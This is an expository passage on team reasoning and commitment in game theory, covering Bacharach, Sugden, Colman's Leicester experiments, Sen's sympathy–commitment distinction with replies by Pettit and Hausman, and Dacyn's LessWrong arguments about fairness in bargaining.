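The two versions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose Nora thinks in terms of "we" in the ten-person game, but each of the other nine has only a 10% chance of doing so and will otherwise hold back. In Bacharach's version, she looks for the plan with the highest expected value for the group, allowing for the chance that some people won't follow it. If the group's aim is the highest total, she contributes, because her contribution raises the total even if nobody else contributes. She can expect to end up about 3 worse off than if nobody contributed. In Sugden's version, she may hold back, because she has little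 assurance about the others.

Bacharach called his version "circumspect" because uncertainty can change the plan. Suppose Nora and Sam can build a boat together and earn 5 each. Anyone who stays away earns 2, and anyone who works on the boat alone earns nothing. Each of them reasons as a member with probability ω (omega) and otherwise stays away. If the plan is to build the boat, the pair's expected total is

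10ω² + 2 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)² = 10ω² − 4ω + 4

If the plan is to stay away, the total is 4. Building is better only if ω is above 0.4, so below that level even a committed member of the pair stays away.

Hofmeyr and Ross prefer to speak of team agency, because people often act for a group without deliberating. A defender who has practised the offside trap for years runs forward with her teammates before she has time to think about what is best for the team. Hofmeyr and Ross believe Stirling's conditional games can represent such cases too. Their point about deliberation seems a useful correction, since the argument from Hi-Lo concerns what would justify choosing High, and people may choose it from habit.

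### Preferences about a group and preferences of a group

A preference about a group is one person's preference, such as Nora's wish that the ten players earn as much as possible in total. A group's preferences, by contrast, are the ranking its members use when they ask what they should do together.

A person may rank outcomes exactly as the group does and still have no reason to choose the group's best option. Suppose Nora and Sam each care only about the pair's total in Hi-Lo. Each person's ranking now matches the pair's, but if each still asks "What should I do, given what the other will do?", neither has a reason to choose High. Bacharach held that people who identify with a group adopt the group's payoff as their aim and come to see themselves as parts of a single agent. Adding a term to a utility function makes only the first of these changes.

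The rankings can also differ. Nora might personally prefer a playground to a sea wall, but as a member of the wall crew she works out how the crew can best protect the town and does her share. While she does this, she still ranks the playground first in her utility function for outcomes.

A prisoner's dilemma can't show which change has happened. In the ten-person game, someone who cared only about the total would contribute no matter what the others did, even if she reasoned individually, and so would a team reasoner with the same aim.

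The theory also leaves the group's aim open. Gold assumes that this aim treats members equally and that the group is better off when its members are, but she notes that the basic idea requires neither assumption. An economist who could choose both the group and its aim after seeing what people did could explain almost anything. Postlewaite made the same complaint about social preferences. Team reasoning therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on such choices.

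### Two experiments

Colman and colleagues looked for this evidence in games where the best combination for the pair wasn't an equilibrium. They recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, through the University of Leicester. Everyone took part in both experiments, and in each one the researchers paid them according to the result of one randomly drawn game.

The first experiment had four stories. In each, participants chose one of five options, each of which assigned an amount to themselves and an amount to an unknown partner. A participant received what she had assigned to herself plus what her partner had assigned to her. Two stories were about raising money for a cause, a charity in one and a campaign against a test site for genetically modified crops in the other, and two were about a prize draw and a game of poker. All the money actually went to the participants. In the table, the selfish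 option is the one that paid the chooser most, and the collective option is the one with the largest total.

| Story | Selfish option (self, partner) | Collective option (self, partner) | Chose selfish | Chose collective | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | £6, £4 | £5, £6 | 35% | 59% | 0.50 |
| Crop campaign | £6, £3 | £4, £6 | 36% | 49% | 0.67 |
| Prize draw | £6, £2 | £5, £6 | 54% | 23% | 0.25 |
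| Poker | £5, £2 | £4, £5 | 59% | 22% | 0.33 |

More than three-quarters of those who chose the collective option in the fund-raising stories expected their partners to do the same. Colman and colleagues conclude that these stories led many people to reason as a team.

Ordinary altruism is a rival explanation. The amounts add up, so the collective option gives the largest total whatever the partner does. Someone who cares enough about her partner's money will therefore choose it without thinking in terms of "we". The last column shows how much weight she must put on each pound her partner receives, relative to a pound of her own. In the charity story, for example, she gives up £1 to get her partner £2 more, so she needs a weight above 0.5.

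The simplest form of this explanation, in which people have fixed weights, predicts that the collective option would be more popular in the prize draw and in poker, where it required less altruism. It was much less popular there. The stories must have had some effect, but they may have changed how much people cared about their partners rather than how they reasoned. Participants may also have answered as if the money were really going to charity, in which case only the total mattered.

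In the second experiment, participants played five games without stories. In each, they chose C, D or E, knowing how much every combination would pay. Two players who chose C did best as a pair, but the only equilibrium was for both to choose E. In Game 1, for instance, two Cs paid £8 each and two Es paid £6 each, but a player who expected the other to choose C could get £9 by choosing D. The last column of the table, calculated from the payoffs, shows which option earns a selfish player the most on average if the partner is equally likely to choose any of the three.

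| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority chose C in every game, although C's lead over E was not statistically significant in Games 2 and 5. Orthodox game theory predicts E in every game, so it predicted the choices poorly.

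The last column suggests that many participants simply chose what was best against a random partner, rather than using anything as elaborate as team reasoning or game theory. This option was the second most popular in the games where it wasn't C. In Game 4, where C was the best choice against a random partner, it was far more popular than in any other game. Colman and colleagues explain the differences between games by how much the pair gained from choosing C and by how risky C was. Selfish players with no idea what to expect from their partner would produce much of the same pattern. Colman and colleagues reject this way of thinking as incoherent, for the same reason they reject Nora's guess in Hi-Lo, but people may still think that way.

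It can't explain why so many chose C in Games 1, 2 and 5. Depending on the game, between 76% and 88% of those who chose C expected their partners to choose it too, so most of them knowingly gave up £1. Altruism could again be the reason. Against a partner who chooses C, a player does better by choosing C if her weight on the partner's money is above one-third, or above one-half in Game 3. People may also treat their own choice as a sign of what others will choose, which would explain their expectations too. If Nora expects Sam to do whatever she does, she compares only the matched outcomes, and C is the best of these in all five games.

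A better test would remove both altruism and guesswork as explanations. Suppose each player again chooses C, D or E. Both get 10 if both choose C, both get 9 if neither does, and both get nothing if only one does. Caring about the partner's payoff changes nothing, because the two payoffs are always equal. If the partner chooses at random, a player gets 6 on average from D or E and only 3.3 from C. Team reasoners would choose C, at least if they were confident about each other, because the pair gets 20 only when both choose it. If most people chose D or E, team reasoning would look much less important than the Leicester results suggest.

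### Sympathy and commitment

Sen reached a similar view by asking what motivates people. In *Rational Fools*, he contrasted two ways of departing from self-interest. With sympathy, concern for others affects a person's own welfare. With commitment, the person may choose an act that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative. If the thought of a flooded neighbour makes Nora miserable, and she mends the wall to feel better, she acts from sympathy. If she would be happier at home but mends the wall because she said she would, she acts from commitment.

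Sen regarded acting from sympathy as egoistic in one respect, since a sympathetic Nora is moved by her own welfare. But welfare alone doesn't always separate sympathy from commitment. Nora may keep her word on a sunny day and enjoy herself, even though she would also have kept it in the rain. Peacock, in a study of Sen's idea of sympathy, argues that the difference lies in the reason that moves a person, whatever happens to her welfare. This seems right, so an observer may need to ask what Nora would have done in worse weather. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen accepted that observing choices isn't enough to show how common commitment is, and held that economists would also need introspection and discussion.

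Sen later separated three assumptions that economists often make together.

| Assumption | What it means | How Nora could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on what she consumes | A neighbour's flood makes her miserable |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She wants the wall to stand after she dies |
| Self-goal choice | She makes each choice only to advance her own goals | She keeps to a rule when breaking it would serve her goals better |

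A utility function that ranks everything a person wants can accommodate violations of the first two assumptions. The third is the controversial one. In the ten-person game with β at 30, Nora's utility is 36 if only she holds back and 35 if all ten contribute, and both numbers already include her desire for other people's cooperation. If she contributes anyway because this is what the ten of them ought to do, she isn't choosing what best serves her goals.

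### Can people act on goals that aren't their own?

Pettit (2005), in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, asks how Sen can think this is possible. On the usual account of action, people do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If Nora deliberately helps Sam get what he wants, then helping him has become one of her aims, at least for the moment. An act that served none of her aims would seem more like an involuntary movement than a choice.

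Pettit thinks Sen assumes that people who act on their own desires must act on standing goals that fit into an integrated system. If Nora's standing goals don't include Sam's project, Sen concludes that she has set her own goals aside. Pettit answers that she has formed a new goal, which may last only as long as the occasion.

In one of Sen's examples, a passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when his neighbour asks him to lower the blind, because the glare is interfering with a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but he lowers the blind. Pettit can say that the passenger now has the goal of letting his neighbour play. But if this were his goal in the ordinary sense, he should be pleased to lend the neighbour a charger and disappointed if the game crashed. He may feel neither, because he wants to avoid standing in the neighbour's way and doesn't care whether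 the neighbour plays.

Pettit is right that the passenger aims to lower the blind, but Sen is also right that we would mispredict his behaviour if we put the neighbour's success at the game into his utility function. Much of the dispute is about how long an aim must last, and how many other choices it must affect, before we call it a person's goal.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who shared many of Sen's doubts about economics, instead proposed accommodating commitment by using "preference" to mean a person's ranking of alternatives after taking everything into account, including duties and promises. Nora's commitment would then help determine her preferences. If she contributes because she promised to, she prefers contributing, and Sen doesn't need several kinds of preference to explain her choice.

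Utility in this ranking sense can represent a person's commitment to keeping a promise. Suppose Nora would be glad if illness excused her from contributing, but she won't break her promise to contribute. We can assign a utility of 36 to being excused, 35 to contributing, and anything below 35 to breaking her promise. Those numbers match both her choices and her relief at being excused.

In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen replies that widening the content of a person's interests or goals isn't enough. He credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but says they still equate rationality with pursuing it. In his view, a person can reasonably have goals besides her own interests. She can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even if those goals include concern for others, because, he argues, living in a society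 gives her reasons to take other people's goals into account.

Hausman could accept all of this and still call the result a preference, and he seems right as a matter of representation. But Sen's older complaint still applies, because we can't learn from a single ranking why Nora contributes. If we know only that she prefers contributing, we don't know whether she would welcome an excuse not to, whether she would still contribute if the others released her from the promise, or whether she wants the project at all. To answer these questions, we need to know about her promise, and Hausman agrees that economists should study what determines preferences.

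The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) includes a defence of Sen's stronger claim. On this view, nobody can pursue another person's goal without making it her own, but this applies only to goals that belong to individuals. People also have shared goals, which we can't reduce to a goal for each person. Nora could then set aside her individual goals and still act on a goal that is partly hers.

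Hi-Lo partly supports this defence. Nora and Sam may each have the goal of maximising the pair's total and still lack the reason to choose High that they would have if they pursued the total together. This shows that a shared goal adds a reason when individual goals leave the choice open, but not that it should override individual goals when the two conflict, as they do in the ten-person game.

### Rival ideas of a fair split

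In July 2018 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as Dacyn, argued that values are part of how people decide as well as what they want. The first of two posts, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, begins with the ultimatum game, where many divisions of the money are possible and people use their ideas of fairness to settle on one. Dacyn argues that if the players' utilities include everything they value, including fairness, the players have nothing left to help them settle on a division, but if the utilities leave fairness out, they don't represent the players' values. Dacyn was worried about plans to build artificial intelligence by giving a purely rational agent a utility function learned from humans, but the argument doesn't depend on those plans.

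One commenter replied that the ultimatum game is hard because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, and that this has nothing to do with utility functions. Anyone who wants fairness, the commenter argued, can put it in their utility function. Dacyn answered that people facing this circular dependence still choose something, and that they can do so because they care about things their utility functions don't yet include.

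Standard theory has an answer for the ultimatum game when both players care only about money. The second player should accept any positive offer, so the first should offer very little. Dacyn's point fits better when neither side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose Nora and Sam must agree on how to divide 100 from a joint project, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each thinks they did more of the work and deserve 60.

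We can try the commenter's suggestion by subtracting any shortfall below 60 from each person's money. Someone who gets x < 60 then has a utility of x − (60 − x), which is positive if x is above 30. Without the fairness term, both would prefer any division that gave each of them something to no agreement. With it, both still prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. If the shortfall counted five times as much, each would need at least 50, so only an equal split would remain, and both would be indifferent between it and no agreement. If the shortfall counted even more, they could never agree. Adding fairness to the utility function therefore narrows the range of possible agreements, but leaves exactly one only by coincidence.

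In the follow-up, Dacyn considers the same kind of dispute and suggests that each side should sometimes refuse, so that they fail to agree 20% of the time and receive 40 each on average. For example, they could toss a coin to decide who proposes. The proposer asks for 60, and the other accepts 80% of the time. Each person then gets 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average over both roles.

The refusals cost both of them money, but they protect each person against a partner with a more biased idea of fairness. If Nora asked for 80 on her turn to propose, Sam could accept with a probability of 60%. Her proposal would then earn her 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average, the same as asking for 60 (0.8 × 60), so she would gain nothing by exaggerating her claim. Dacyn calls this second concern "meta-fairness", and doubts that there is a principled way to divide Sam's decision-making into a utility function that contains the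 first kind of fairness and a decision procedure that contains the second.

The commenter's remedy doesn't work well for meta-fairness. Suppose Sam's utility function includes a penalty for accepting an offer of 40. If accepting is still better than refusing, he should always accept, and if it is worse, he should always refuse. He would be willing to accept 80% of the time only if the two were exactly equal, and even then his utility function would not favour 80% over any other figure. Accepting 80% of the time makes sense as a policy because of how it affects what Nora asks for.

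But this also makes the two kinds of fairness easier to separate than Dacyn thinks. Suppose Sam receives one offer of 40 from a stranger who doesn't know his policy and will never learn what he did. If he usually refuses such offers only to discourage excessive demands, he should accept this one. If he still refuses, he dislikes the unfair division itself, and that dislike belongs in his utility function. Dacyn accepts that people may value fairness for its own sake or for tactical reasons, and this test would distinguish them in many cases.

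Another commenter pointed out that game theorists don't usually expect to solve a game with several players from each player's utility maximisation alone, and Dacyn largely conceded the point. If so, utility functions can include fairness, as the commenters said, but including it may still leave people without a decision, as Dacyn said. In Hi-Lo, for example, Nora and Sam can want exactly the same outcome and still need a way to choose it together.
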